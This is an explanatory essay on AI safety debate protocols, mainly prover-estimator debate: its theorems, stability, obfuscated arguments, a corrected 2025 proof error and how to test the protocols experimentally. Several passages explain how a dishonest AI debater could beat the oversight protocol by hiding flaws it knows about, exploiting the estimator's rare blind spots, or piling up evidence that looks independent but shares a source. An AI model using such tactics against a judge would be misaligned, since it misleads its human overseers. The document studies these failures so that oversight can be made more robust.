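Suppose the earlier factoring example has ten intervals instead of a million. Bob knows that x is composite, so he gives Alice's claim that it is prime a probability of zero, and she gets nothing from the opening draw. Exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, and we assume that, as far as either debater can tell, it is equally likely to be any of them. Bob therefore says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 1 in 10 chance of being the false one.

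Under the estimator's joint distribution, exactly one of the ten subclaims is always false, so x is certain to be composite, which agrees with his earlier estimate of zero for x being prime. If he had treated the subclaims as independent, each 90% likely to be true, the chance of all ten being true would have been 35%. Alice could then have said that zero was too low and received the difference as her reward.

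She now has to pick an interval and bet against Bob's 90%. If she says "too high", she gains 0.9 when the interval contains the factor and loses 0.1 when it doesn't. With a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right interval, she breaks even on average. If a hunch raised her chance to 15%, she would gain 0.05 on average, which is the difference between 15% and 10%. In general, if she picks the false subclaim out of q with probability a, her expected gain is a − 1/q, multiplied by the weight of the round.

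More splitting doesn't help her. When she divides her chosen interval into ten smaller ones, Bob says there is a 90% chance that none contains the factor and a 10% chance that exactly one does, so each has a 1% chance of containing it. After the next split, each interval has a 0.1% chance. By the time a person checks a single number, Bob is nearly certain that it isn't a factor, and he is nearly always right.

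### Probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth

Bob's 10% estimate is wrong for every interval, because one interval certainly contains the factor and the other nine certainly don't. His estimates are good enough only because Alice can't exploit their errors.

The idea comes from research on prediction. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked what it could mean for a patient's predicted 70% chance of surviving five years to be correct, when the patient either will or won't survive. In one of their examples, half of a population is certain to have some outcome, the other half is certain not to, and no efficient method can tell the two halves apart. Anyone with limited computing power can then do no better than predict 50% for everyone, and couldn't distinguish the real outcomes from fair coin tosses.

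Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a version of this definition. A test, f, receives a question, a set of answers to its subclaims and Bob's probabilities for them, and it returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, up to an error of δ, if every test in a given family satisfies

|average of f on the true answers − average of f on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities| < δ.

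The averages are over the whole distribution of questions. The family contains every test computable with q calls to Alice and a little arithmetic, so it includes Alice's own decisions about which subclaim to pick and which way to bet. If she could find subclaims where Bob's probabilities were wrong, her method would itself be a test that distinguished his probabilities from the truth.

The soundness proof uses this fact twice in each round. Alice's reward depends on a draw from Bob's distribution over the subclaims. Replacing that draw with the true answers changes her average reward by less than δ, because otherwise the reward formula would be a test that could tell the two apart. True answers to the subclaims give the true answer to the claim, so Alice is now betting on whether p, Bob's earlier probability for that claim, was too high or too low. Since p came from the distribution Bob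 gave one round before, which was also indistinguishable from the truth, this bet earns her less than δ on average. She therefore earns no more than 2δ on average in any round, however she argues.

The rest of Alice's reward comes from the opening draw, which by the same reasoning matches her answer about as often as the truth does. This part is therefore roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so the only dependable way for her to increase her reward is to answer more questions correctly.

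The definition limits what Alice may see. Dwork and colleagues describe four kinds of auditor. The first sees only outcomes, the second also sees the predictions for the cases in front of it, the third may also ask for predictions about other cases, and the fourth may read the predictor's code. Alice is the second kind, since she sees only Bob's probabilities for her own subclaims. For the first two kinds, a predictor's size needs to grow only in proportion to the size of the tests and to 1/δ². For the other two, the known constructions have 1/δ² in an exponent, and under plausible assumptions no construction of polynomial size exists. Letting Alice cross-examine Bob about other claims could therefore make his task far harder. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether some protocol could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination, which prover-estimator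 debate gives up, and still avoid obfuscated arguments.

### A strategy that exists but that nobody can compute

The proof still has to show that Bob can produce such probabilities without vastly more computing power than Alice. It constructs his strategy using online gradient descent, which improves a guess through many small corrections.

Bob starts by giving every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability. If a test can distinguish his probabilities from the truth by at least δ, the procedure uses that test to correct them. For example, suppose Alice can recognise subclaims that rest on retracted studies, and these are nearly always false. A test that returns 1 whenever such a subclaim is marked true will return 1 more often on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities than on the true answers. The correction lowers Bob's probability for subclaims of that kind and leaves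 the others unchanged. The procedure stops when no test in the family can distinguish his probabilities from the truth by δ or more.

The corrections have to stop fairly soon. By a standard result about gradient descent, the average advantage of the tests over T corrections is at most 3 × √(2^q/T). Each correction needs an advantage of at least δ, so there can be at most 9 × 2^q/δ² corrections. With three subclaims (q = 3) and δ = 1%, the limit is 720,000.

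Bob's finished strategy is a circuit that applies these corrections in order and calls Alice whenever a test requires it. The circuit has size

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question and η is the error that the theorem allows in Alice's average payoff. The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob works with all 2^q combinations of subclaims. The number of corrections grows with 2^q, each correction adjusts 2^q probabilities, and the proof allows another factor of 2^q for writing out the whole distribution. The factor d²/η² arises because the rounds share the allowance η, so δ has to shrink as d grows.

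Nobody can run this descent in practice, because deciding whether a test succeeds, and in which direction to correct, requires comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. The finished circuit doesn't need the true answers because the corrections are already built into it, but choosing those corrections does require them. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a way to find him.

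In practice, ordinary training would have to find a debater with the right strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that most theoretical work on debate ignores this problem by analysing debaters who already know how the judge decides. In the paper's model, debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. The paper constructs cases in which competing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), agents trained on prover-estimator games settled into degenerate strategies.

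The size of the circuit is a separate concern. Suppose each claim has five subclaims, ρ is 2, there are ten splits, and the question is 1,000 bits long. To guarantee that Alice answers at least 95% of questions correctly, η has to be about 1/200,000. Even if the constant hidden by the O is only 1, the formula gives about 7 × 10²⁰ gates. The complete tree has fewer than ten million questions at the bottom, so at this size the bound is no better than having the debaters work through the whole tree. The bound can be an improvement in much deeper debates, but only if ρ² is smaller than q, because the required 1/η² grows like ρ^(2d) while the tree grows like q^d. The number of subclaims also has to stay small, because going from five to ten raises 2^(3q) from about 33,000 to about a billion.

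This is an upper bound, and a much smaller Bob may do just as well. UK AISI lists another open problem, which is whether any factors in the formula can be removed or the bound is already tight. Whatever Bob's size, the person has little work to do, since each debate requires only one human judgement.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 6.1 has two halves:

- Completeness: suppose that for all but a share γ of questions the honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim she raises, and that for all but a share γ her argument is ρ-stable. Then on all but a share 2γ of questions, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
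- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob of the size given above who holds her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly.

The soundness bound requires no assumptions about Alice's argument. It holds even if she raises subclaims that nobody can answer, or makes the conclusion depend on a single one of them.

Theorem 6.2 combines the two halves into a statement about equilibria. Let ε be a small tolerance. With payoffs measured in units of 1/ρ^(d+1), an honest Alice with a stable argument earns 1 per question. If she can always switch to honesty, she can secure an average of at least 1 − 2ε. If she instead answers a share w of questions wrongly, Bob's best reply limits her average to 1 − w + ε, or 1 − w + 2ε if he plays slightly below his best. In an approximate equilibrium, switching can gain her at most another ε, so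 1 − 2ε can't exceed 1 − w + 3ε. This means w is at most 5ε, and she answers at least 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ε = 1%, that is at least 95%.

The conditions are much stricter than the conclusion. Provability and stability may each fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, which is about one in 200,000 in the example with ten splits and ρ = 2. The limit is this low because an honest Alice earns only 1/2048 per question but could lose 1 or more on a question where her argument breaks down, so a few such questions would wipe out her earnings from thousands of others.

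According to the theorems, Alice's average payoff stays below a known threshold if no stable arguments exist that the debaters can prove, so a developer could in principle tell from the payoff whether training had succeeded. In this example, the developer would have to measure an average payoff of about 1/2048 in a game whose last round alone can add or subtract up to 1.

Theorem 6.2 concerns Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice is the leader. The order matters because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers. Suppose Alice always puts her false subclaim third. A Bob built to respond to her will say that the third subclaim is false and the others are true. If a different Alice puts the false subclaim fourth, this Bob will confidently call it true, and she can bet against him and collect nearly the full reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several training updates for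 Bob after each update for Alice, so that she always trains against a Bob who has adapted to her current strategy.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, because the tests in the proof are averages. If Bob has a blind spot on one question in a billion, it barely affects any test, so his probabilities still count as indistinguishable from the truth. Alice may know about the blind spot and win with a false answer whenever such a question comes up.

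### Bob must know what Alice knows

A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes the two have the same heuristics, as copies of one model or similar models would. The theorem includes this assumption by letting Bob call Alice at every gate of his circuit. Irving added that the paper never stated the assumption in words because debate researchers had taken it for granted for years.

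The factoring example shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose Alice made x by multiplying two primes, so she knows the factor. She claims that x is prime, and at each split she picks the interval that contains the factor, until a single number is left. Bob is almost certain that this number doesn't divide x. Alice says he is wrong, the judge does the division, and she receives nearly the full reward of 1, far more than she would have received for an honest answer. She has shown that her own answer was false, but the rules reward her for Bob's errors, not for whether her claim survives.

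Two copies of the same model could be in this position if one did the work and the other saw only the result. Irving thinks that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if the two are similar and Bob can see either her thoughts or the context she worked in. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against. Any result of this type, he wrote, needs "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant". Using one model for both roles largely answers Chen and colleagues' objection about equal ability, but a developer would still have to ensure that Alice knows nothing about her own flaws that Bob doesn't.

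A later protocol by Li and colleagues removes the requirement. Alice commits to an answer for every subclaim, and Bob no longer gives any probabilities. He first checks whether the split is too sensitive, and if it is, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with the chance of picking each one set by the agreed rule and Alice's answers. If her main claim is false, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim each time, whatever she knows and however strong she is. He needs to understand how her argument fits together, but he doesn't need any idea which part is false.

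The guarantee also holds for each question separately, but it requires the debaters to repeat the debate many times. With ρ = 2 and ten splits, a single debate may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so catching it with 95% probability takes about 3,100 debates, each ending with a human judgement. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. A checker who is right 95% of the time has to make at least 922 queries when every split is as sensitive as the rules allow and no two questions at the bottom are the same.

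Neither protocol helps an honest Alice if her argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Barnes was impressed by the technical work on prover-estimator debate but doubted that it solved the original examples of obfuscated arguments, where the difficulty was telling them apart from honest ones.

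## Which arguments are stable enough for prover-estimator debate?

In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward only if her argument is stable. With d splits and a stability factor of ρ, her guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), so a large ρ can reduce the guarantee for a long argument to almost nothing.

### How much an error can grow

Bob's error on a subclaim is the distance between his probability for it and the truth, which counts as 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. A split is ρ-stable if, for every joint distribution Bob could give,

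|implied probability of the claim − truth of the claim| ≤ ρ × Bob's largest error on any subclaim.

In the Vermeer example, all five lines of evidence hold up and the rule requires at least three. Suppose Bob's error on each line is at most δ. The trusted draw from his distribution then gets at most 5δ lines wrong on average. The verdict is wrong only if three or more lines are wrong, which has probability at most 5δ/3, so ρ is 5/3. Bob reaches this limit by making his errors coincide, for example by giving a 40% chance that three lines fail together.

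The same calculation works for any rule that counts subclaims. If t subclaims support the right verdict and at least m of them must change to overturn it, ρ is t/m. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a majority vote in which two-thirds of the subclaims support the right verdict, so ρ is 4.

| Rule | Correct answers | Changes needed to overturn the verdict | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | all five true | 3 of 5 | 5/3 |
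| At least three of five | three true, two false | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| More than half of 30 | 20 true, 10 false | 5 of 20 | 4 |
| All q | all true | 1 of q | q |
| All q | one false | 1 of 1 | 1 |

The last two rows use the same rule. An argument that a proof fails at a particular step is as stable as an argument can be, but an argument that every step is correct becomes less stable with each step added to the proof.

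No split can have a ρ below 1, because Bob can always assign 10% probability to some combination of answers that gives the wrong verdict and 90% to the true combination. His error is then ten percentage points on the claim and at most ten on any subclaim.

### Why Bob does best by being honest

In the completeness proof, an honest Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim, so she can always tell whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. After each split, she picks the subclaim where his error is largest.

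Suppose there are two splits, and let e₂, e₁ and e₀ be Bob's errors on the main claim, the subclaim Alice picks next and the one she picks last. Her average gains are then at least:

- Opening draw: (1 − e₂)/ρ³
- Round 2: e₂/ρ² − e₁/ρ
- Round 1: e₁/ρ − e₀
- Round 0: e₀

In round 2, Alice bets that Bob's new distribution will imply an estimate closer to the truth than his old one, which was off by e₂. Stability limits the new error to ρe₁, so she gains at least (e₂ − ρe₁)/ρ², where 1/ρ² is the weight of the round. Round 1 works the same way. In round 0, a person supplies the truth, so she gains all of Bob's remaining error.

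When we add up the four lines, e₁/ρ and e₀ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. What remains is

(1 − e₂)/ρ³ + e₂/ρ² = (1 + (ρ − 1)e₂)/ρ³.

Since ρ is at least 1, Bob can't reduce this below 1/ρ³, his loss if he is honest throughout. With more splits, there are more middle terms, which cancel in the same way.

The painting shows the cancellation in numbers. There is one split, and with ρ = 5/3 the opening draw is worth 0.36, round 1 is worth 0.6 and round 0 is worth 1. An honest Bob loses 0.36. Suppose that he instead gives the painting a probability of 60%, and then has four options for the five lines of evidence:

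| Probability implied for the painting | Probability of each line | Opening draw | Round 1 | Round 0 | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.216 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.456 |
| 80% | 88% | 0.216 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.456 |
| 60% | 76% | 0.216 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.456 |
| 0% | 40% | 0.216 | −0.36 | 0.60 | 0.456 |

Bob can confess at once, gradually or not at all. He can even double down and win round 1, as in the last row. The total is always 0.456, because whatever he gains in one round he loses in the next.

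The proof requires Alice to find Bob's largest error every time, which is demanding. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems written for the 2025 version of the protocol, includes the question of whether a proof could require less accuracy from her.

### The error in the 2025 theorem

The error in the June 2025 main theorem came from defining stability with conditional probabilities. Bob took the subclaims in order, and a random draw marked each one true or false before he gave a probability for the next. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error and fixed it by using marginal probabilities instead, which are Bob's probabilities for each subclaim before any draw.

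Conditional probabilities had seemed a natural choice. Barnes and Christiano had adopted them in 2020 so that a debater who knows that either A or B is false, but not which, could say that A is 50% likely and that B is certainly false if A is true. Separate 50% estimates for A and B would lose the relationship between them. In the corrected protocol, Bob expresses that relationship through a joint distribution.

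The factoring example with ten intervals shows what goes wrong. Exactly one interval contains a factor, and neither debater knows which. Under the 2025 rules, Bob gives the first subclaim, "no factor here", a 90% probability. If the draw marks it true, he gives the second 8/9, and so on. If the draws mark the first nine true, which happens in one debate in ten, he has to give the tenth zero, because one of the ten must be false. But the draws carry no information about where the factor is, so the tenth subclaim is still true 90% of the time. Alice picks it, says that zero is too low, and gains 0.9 on average.

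She can also profit from the other draws. If she always picks the subclaim that the draw marked false and says that Bob's probability was too low, she gains about 0.19 per debate. Under the 2025 rewards, the guarantee for an honest answer in a debate with one split was less than 1/64, or about 0.016. Bob could avoid this loss by saying 90% whatever the draws, but those estimates would contradict his earlier zero for x being prime, and Alice's reward for that contradiction would also be larger than the honest payoff.

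The 2025 soundness proof doesn't account for this because it assumes Bob bases his probability for the chosen subclaim on the true answers to the earlier ones, but in the game he bases it on random answers. If he gives marginal probabilities instead, he says 90% for each interval regardless of the draw, so Alice breaks even.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's probability for a subclaim | depends on the answers drawn for earlier subclaims | the same whatever the draw |
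| Stability factor | below 1 | 1 or more |
| Weight of round k | r^k, where r = ε(1 − ρ)/4 and ε is the size of error considered | ρ^(−k) |
| Honest payoff | at least (1 − ε) × r^(d+1) | at least 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Bound on Bob's circuit | O(q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η²) | O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²) |

The repair makes stability harder to achieve. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that an argument can be made stable whenever enough independent evidence supports the human judgements it ultimately rests on. They used John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts, which replaces each part with a majority vote among several copies. This works if errors can't coincide. The old definition ensured that they couldn't, because it limited Bob's error on each subclaim whatever had happened to the others. The new definition limits only his overall error on each subclaim, so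 he can make his errors coincide where they do the most damage.

Take a ten-step argument in which every step is right, and suppose Bob's error on each subclaim is at most one percentage point. His error on the conclusion can then be as large as this:

| Argument | Conditional probabilities (2025) | Marginal probabilities (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, all of which must hold | 9.6% | 10% |
| Ten steps, each decided by a majority of five pieces of evidence | 0.01% | 16.7% |

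Voting made the argument about a thousand times less sensitive under the old definition, but it makes the argument more sensitive under the new one. Bob only has to claim a 16.7% chance that three of the five pieces behind some step fail together. Because this is spread over 50 pieces, his error on each is only one percentage point.

### What a stable argument saves

A proof of T steps, all of which must be right, gains nothing from prover-estimator debate. Suppose Alice splits it into two halves, then splits the half she picks, and so on down to a single step. Both halves must be right, so ρ is 2, and there are log T levels. Her honest payoff is therefore

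1/2^(log T + 1) = 1/(2T).

This is also the reward gap, the average difference in reward between always answering correctly and always answering wrongly against a Bob who plays well. For a proof of 1,024 steps, it is 1/2,048. If a proof of T steps has one false step, a person who reads a random step has a 1/T chance of finding it, so the debate gives a training signal about as weak as a random check. It takes on the order of T debates, each with one human judgement, for the signal to become useful, and a person could read the whole proof with that many judgements. Splitting the proof more ways at each level doesn't help. A proof of 1,000 steps split ten ways at each level has only three levels, but ρ is 10 and the payoff is 1/10,000.

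An argument built from unanimous majorities of five does much better. With ten levels, it has almost 9.8 million questions at the bottom, and the honest payoff is 1/276. If all five subclaims had to hold at every level, the payoff would be about 1 in 49 million. In general, the payoff for majorities of five is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of questions, so debate could save a great deal of human work on arguments of this kind.

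However, few arguments consist only of majorities. AISI expects most to have at least one unstable point, such as an early step in which Alice spells out what the question means. In the painting example, the museum may or may not count a work by Vermeer's assistants. If Alice gets this wrong, the five lines of evidence don't matter. Adding one subclaim that must hold raises ρ for that split from 5/3 to 8/3. The protocol uses the same ρ for every round, so a single split like this in a ten-level debate cuts the honest payoff from 1/276 to about 1/48,500. The cancellation in the proof would also work with a different factor for each round, which would make the payoff about 1/441. AISI notes that the 2025 theorems avoid the problem of such steps by assuming that everyone, including Bob, already knows how to handle them, which is unrealistic for a debate in ordinary language.

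The rule for combining the evidence may also be wrong. If three of the five lines of evidence about the painting come from the same dealer's file, one forgery could make all three look sound, and "at least three of five" would be a bad rule. AISI warns that a judge can become overconfident when an AI system offers many pieces of evidence that look independent but share a source.

### How large Bob may have to be

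Human labour is only one cost, and the bound on Bob's circuit gives an idea of the computing cost. Take unanimous majorities of five again, so that q = 5 and ρ = 5/3, and let the allowed error, η, be 0.1 times the honest payoff. Leaving out the length of the question, n, and the constant that the O hides, the bound is

5 × 2¹⁵ × d² × 100 × (25/9)^(d+1).

The alternative is to work through every question at the bottom of the tree, of which there are 5^d.

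| Levels (d) | Questions at the bottom | Bound on Bob's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 43 | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10³⁰ |
| 60 | 8.7 × 10⁴¹ | 6.9 × 10³⁷ |

The bound first falls below the size of the tree at 43 levels, when both are around 10³⁰, far more than any computer could handle. That assumes an error of 0.1, which by Theorem 6.2 guarantees only that Alice answers half the questions correctly. To guarantee 95%, the error must be 0.01, and the bound then first falls below the tree's size at 52 levels.

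These figures illustrate an upper bound and don't predict how large Bob needs to be. Including n and the hidden constant could push the crossing deeper. Changing the group size doesn't help much. The crossing comes at about 10³⁶ questions for unanimous majorities of three and about 10³⁰ for majorities of seven. With the two-thirds majority, ρ² is 16, so the bound can fall below the size of the tree only if each claim has at least 17 subclaims. At 17, the factor 2^(3q) is already about 2 × 10¹⁵. For a step-by-step proof, ρ equals q and the bound never falls below the size of the tree.

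### Barnes's objections

Barnes raised several objections in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was discussing the 2025 version, but most of what she wrote still applies.

Barnes first pointed out that the original definition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct, because it required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. The corrected definition admits such proofs, with ρ = q, but debate then saves nothing over reading them, so the practical conclusion is the same. Barnes also thought that stability was only part of what matters, since an argument can be made more stable by making it longer. She thought the thing to measure was how fast the judge gets evidence about who is lying as the debate moves down the tree. The honest payoff, 1/ρ^(d+1), is a reasonable measure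 of this.

Irving replied that Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims, a third requirement besides stability and compactness. Without this requirement, she could rewrite any problem as polynomials over a finite field, as in Shamir's single-prover proof. The rewritten argument would always have plenty of independent evidence, and hence be stable, but that evidence would consist of values she might have no feasible way to calculate.

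Barnes also doubted that the paper should change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case sketch, asked whether this was because she had known all along that the problem concerned only completeness, or because she thought the Bob in the soundness proof was too hard to obtain to matter in practice. She answered that she had always seen it as a problem of completeness. A judge can easily get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is to get soundness without also ignoring honest arguments.

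A ten-step proof shows what she means. Every step is right, but a dishonest Bob gives the conclusion a probability of zero and says exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. He therefore gives every step 90%, the same as an honest Bob gives each of the ten intervals in the factoring example. Alice picks a step, says 90% is too low, and gains 0.1 when a person confirms that the step is right. If she makes the same bet in the factoring example, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, averaging zero. The two debates look identical until that loss. With a million steps, the honest Alice would gain a millionth per debate, and the loss that exposes a dishonest Alice would come once in a million debates.

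Barnes thinks the protocol doesn't solve the physics examples from 2020. For those debates, Barnes and Christiano published two partly expanded honest arguments, each with around 30 claims even though less than half of the tree was filled in. At the bottom of the trees, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). The 2020 post had already concluded that a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough to search at random for a flaw, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. Its authors believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

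Barnes thought debate could still work if obfuscated arguments rarely come up in practice. They might be hard to construct for most claims, or whatever a model knows might usually have a compact, stable argument behind it. She thought exceptions to the second possibility were easy to find, and cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without ever seeing a translated text. Such a model may know what a sentence means only because that reading fits patterns across a huge amount of text. But these cases may be uncommon, and she conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

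The other is a protocol that can detect when the debaters would be able to locate any flaw in an argument. Mathematicians can usually tell quickly whether a step in the correctness proof of a primality test is sound, because they have concepts that match the structure of the proof, but nobody has concepts that tell them which interval contains a factor of a large number. A judge who could verify this difference could trust the long proof and distrust the long list of intervals, even though neither argument is stable. Prover-estimator debate cannot use such knowledge.

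Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. Pfau considered it a priority to find out how often stable arguments exist, and suggested that questions like "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" might be difficult. Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about what a textbook author would find natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this case.

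### Leaving proofs to a proof checker

One proposal is to leave mathematical subclaims to proof checkers such as Lean and debate only the rest. This would remove the arguments on which prover-estimator debate does worst. A checked proof enters the debate as a single subclaim whose answer both debaters know, so its length no longer affects ρ. Suppose an engineer's case for a bridge design includes a derivation of 10,000 steps. If Alice must split the derivation to defend it, that part alone reduces her honest payoff to less than 1/10,000. If Lean checks it, the debaters can concentrate on the measurements of the steel and the expected traffic, where several independent tests could support the same conclusion.

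Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the engineer intended, and one wrong definition can make a correct proof irrelevant. That decision is an unstable point of the kind AISI describes, although one statement may be much easier for a person to check than 10,000 steps.

Proof checkers would help less with the physics questions. A computer can solve the equations for a floating iceberg once a person has written them down. But the difficulty in those debates often came earlier, in decisions that a proof checker can't make, such as what counted as "the iceberg".

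## Which parts of these guarantees can an experiment test?

Experiments can test whether the assumptions of a debate theorem hold for particular models, judges and tasks. They can't refute a correctly proved theorem, because it applies only when its assumptions hold. If the wrong answer wins more often than the theorem allows, at least one assumption has failed.

### What a result can show

Theorem 6.2 for prover-estimator debate implies that, with a tolerance of 1%, Alice answers at least 95% of questions correctly. Suppose she answers only 80% correctly in an experiment. Training may have stopped short of an equilibrium, or her arguments may have been unstable. She may have been unable to answer her own subclaims, or may have known about flaws that Bob didn't. The judge may have made mistakes. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so the experimenter has to measure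 the assumptions separately.

A good result can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher thinks the assumptions have a 50% chance of holding, and that if they hold, the judge will be right at least 95% of the time. If the questions are so easy that the judge has an 80% chance of scoring that well even when the assumptions fail, such a score raises the researcher's confidence in the assumptions only to 56%. If that chance is 10%, confidence rises to 91%. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier studies in which simple oversight methods had seemed to work. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

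Researchers can learn little from some failures because the theorems are about which strategies exist. Soundness means that for every Alice there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her reward down. If no trained Bob can do this, a better one may still exist. Researchers learn more from a success, because a trained Bob who keeps Alice's reward down to the predicted level is an example of what the theorem describes, though only against that Alice.

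An experiment can also expose a mistake in a proof. Under the June 2025 rules for prover-estimator debate, a false claim in the ten-interval factoring game could earn Alice more than the reward guaranteed for an honest answer. A short simulation that placed the false subclaim at random would have revealed the problem without any language model.

### Measuring the assumptions

A prompted debater is a language model that someone has told to debate but not trained on the debate game. Prompted models can supply some of the assumptions but not others:

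| Assumption | What to measure | Can prompted models supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal play | How much one debater's average reward rises when it alone gets more training | No, because no training has adapted them to the game |
| Shared knowledge | Whether Bob can find the flaws that Alice can find | Largely, if both are the same model and see the same context |
| Provability by the debaters | How often the honest debater can correctly answer every subclaim it raises | Only on tasks well within their ability |
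| Stability | How much errors in the subclaims can change the verdict, in the worst case | On some tasks, if the model finds an argument with enough independent support |
| Accurate judge | The judge's error rate on the questions that debates end with | On some tasks, but a model's error rate doesn't reveal a person's |

An experimenter can test for shared knowledge with a procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest for estimating uncertainty. After Alice writes an argument, the experimenter prompts both Alice and Bob to label each step in turn as true or false, and compares the probabilities they assign to the words "true" and "false". If Alice assigns a low probability to "true" for a step where Bob assigns a high one, the step may contain a flaw that Alice detects and Bob misses.

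Provability is a strict requirement because one wrong answer can invalidate an argument. If Alice splits a claim into five subclaims and each of those into five more, she has 30 subclaims to answer. A model that is right about each one 99% of the time, independently, has a 74% chance of getting all 30 right. With a third level there are 155 subclaims, and the chance falls to 21%.

Stability can be calculated exactly when the rule for combining subclaims is known. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ-stability is the same as a bound on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of Boolean functions. Each set of subclaims whose reversal would change the verdict gets a weight, and the weights of the sets containing any one subclaim may add up to at most 1. The smallest ρ that works is the largest possible total weight. In the Vermeer example, at least three of five true lines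 of evidence must hold up, so reversing any three changes the verdict. There are ten sets of three, and each line belongs to six of them, so each set can have a weight of 1/6. The total is 10/6, or 5/3, the value of ρ found earlier.

For an argument in ordinary language, the experimenter could ask the judge for a verdict on each of the 32 combinations of true and false subclaims, then do the same calculation. The verdicts would also show whether the judge follows the rule the debaters think he follows.

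When a model stands in for a human judge, Buhl and colleagues separate the person's error about the world from the model's error in predicting the person. An experiment that compares the model's verdicts with known answers does not measure either error separately.

### Prompted debaters are not at an equilibrium

In the theorems' equilibrium, each model's policy, meaning how it would play in every possible debate, is close to the best reply to the other's. A prompted model's policy comes from its general training, and nothing has rewarded it for winning this game.

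The resulting error could go either way. A prompted liar may argue badly, which would make debate look more reliable than it would be against a trained liar, or a prompted honest debater may miss easy refutations, which would make debate look less reliable. Lechner and colleagues distinguish training a model to compute the right function from checking whether a trained model does so. Experiments with prompted debaters don't address the training problem.

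An experimenter can hold Alice fixed and train Bob further to look for strategies he wasn't using. If his reward hardly rises, he was probably already close to a best reply, though the training may have missed a better strategy. The later protocol by Li and colleagues should be easier to test in this respect, because honesty is a dominant strategy in it. An experimenter could fix an honest debater and test it against many different opponents, without having to bring both sides to an equilibrium.

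### A hidden text is not a hard problem

According to Buhl and colleagues, most earlier debate experiments used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long texts. These experiments usually rely on an information gap, where the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. The gap stands in for a difference in ability, but a judge with the text and enough time to read it wouldn't need the debaters. In the theorems about computing power, everyone can see the question, but the judge still can't work out the answer alone.

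The difference matters most for obfuscated arguments. A debater who can read the whole story can usually find the passage that refutes a false claim about it, so the debater is unlikely to know that a flaw exists without being able to find it. Even if obfuscated arguments don't appear in such an experiment, they could still appear in debates about mathematics or research plans. Buhl and colleagues report that the accuracy gains from information-gap experiments had not carried over to tasks with a smaller gap or none.

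Information-gap tasks resemble the setting of debate query complexity, where the debaters know a long input and the judge reads only a few bits of it. Checking that a quotation comes from the text is similar to reading a few of those bits. If the judge can do this, the experiment could test whether a few well-chosen passages are enough for the right verdict.

### Growth needs a range of sizes

Many of the theorems describe how a quantity, such as the number of bits a judge reads, grows with problem size, and an experiment at a single size can't test that growth. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a judge can settle a debate about a circuit with s gates by reading log s + 3 bits. For 1,024 gates, this is 13 bits, but s^0.37 is also about 13 at that size. Testing a second, much larger size would separate the two formulas, since with a million gates the first gives 23 bits and the second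 about 166. A bound with no stated constant, such as O(log n), is even harder to test, because some constant will fit any finite set of results.

The result of an experiment also depends on how many levels the debate has. A debater who chooses correctly 95% of the time at each level gets through two levels without a mistake 90% of the time, but through ten levels only 60% of the time. A two-level experiment could therefore look like a success even though the same models would fail in the long debates where the theory predicts the largest savings.

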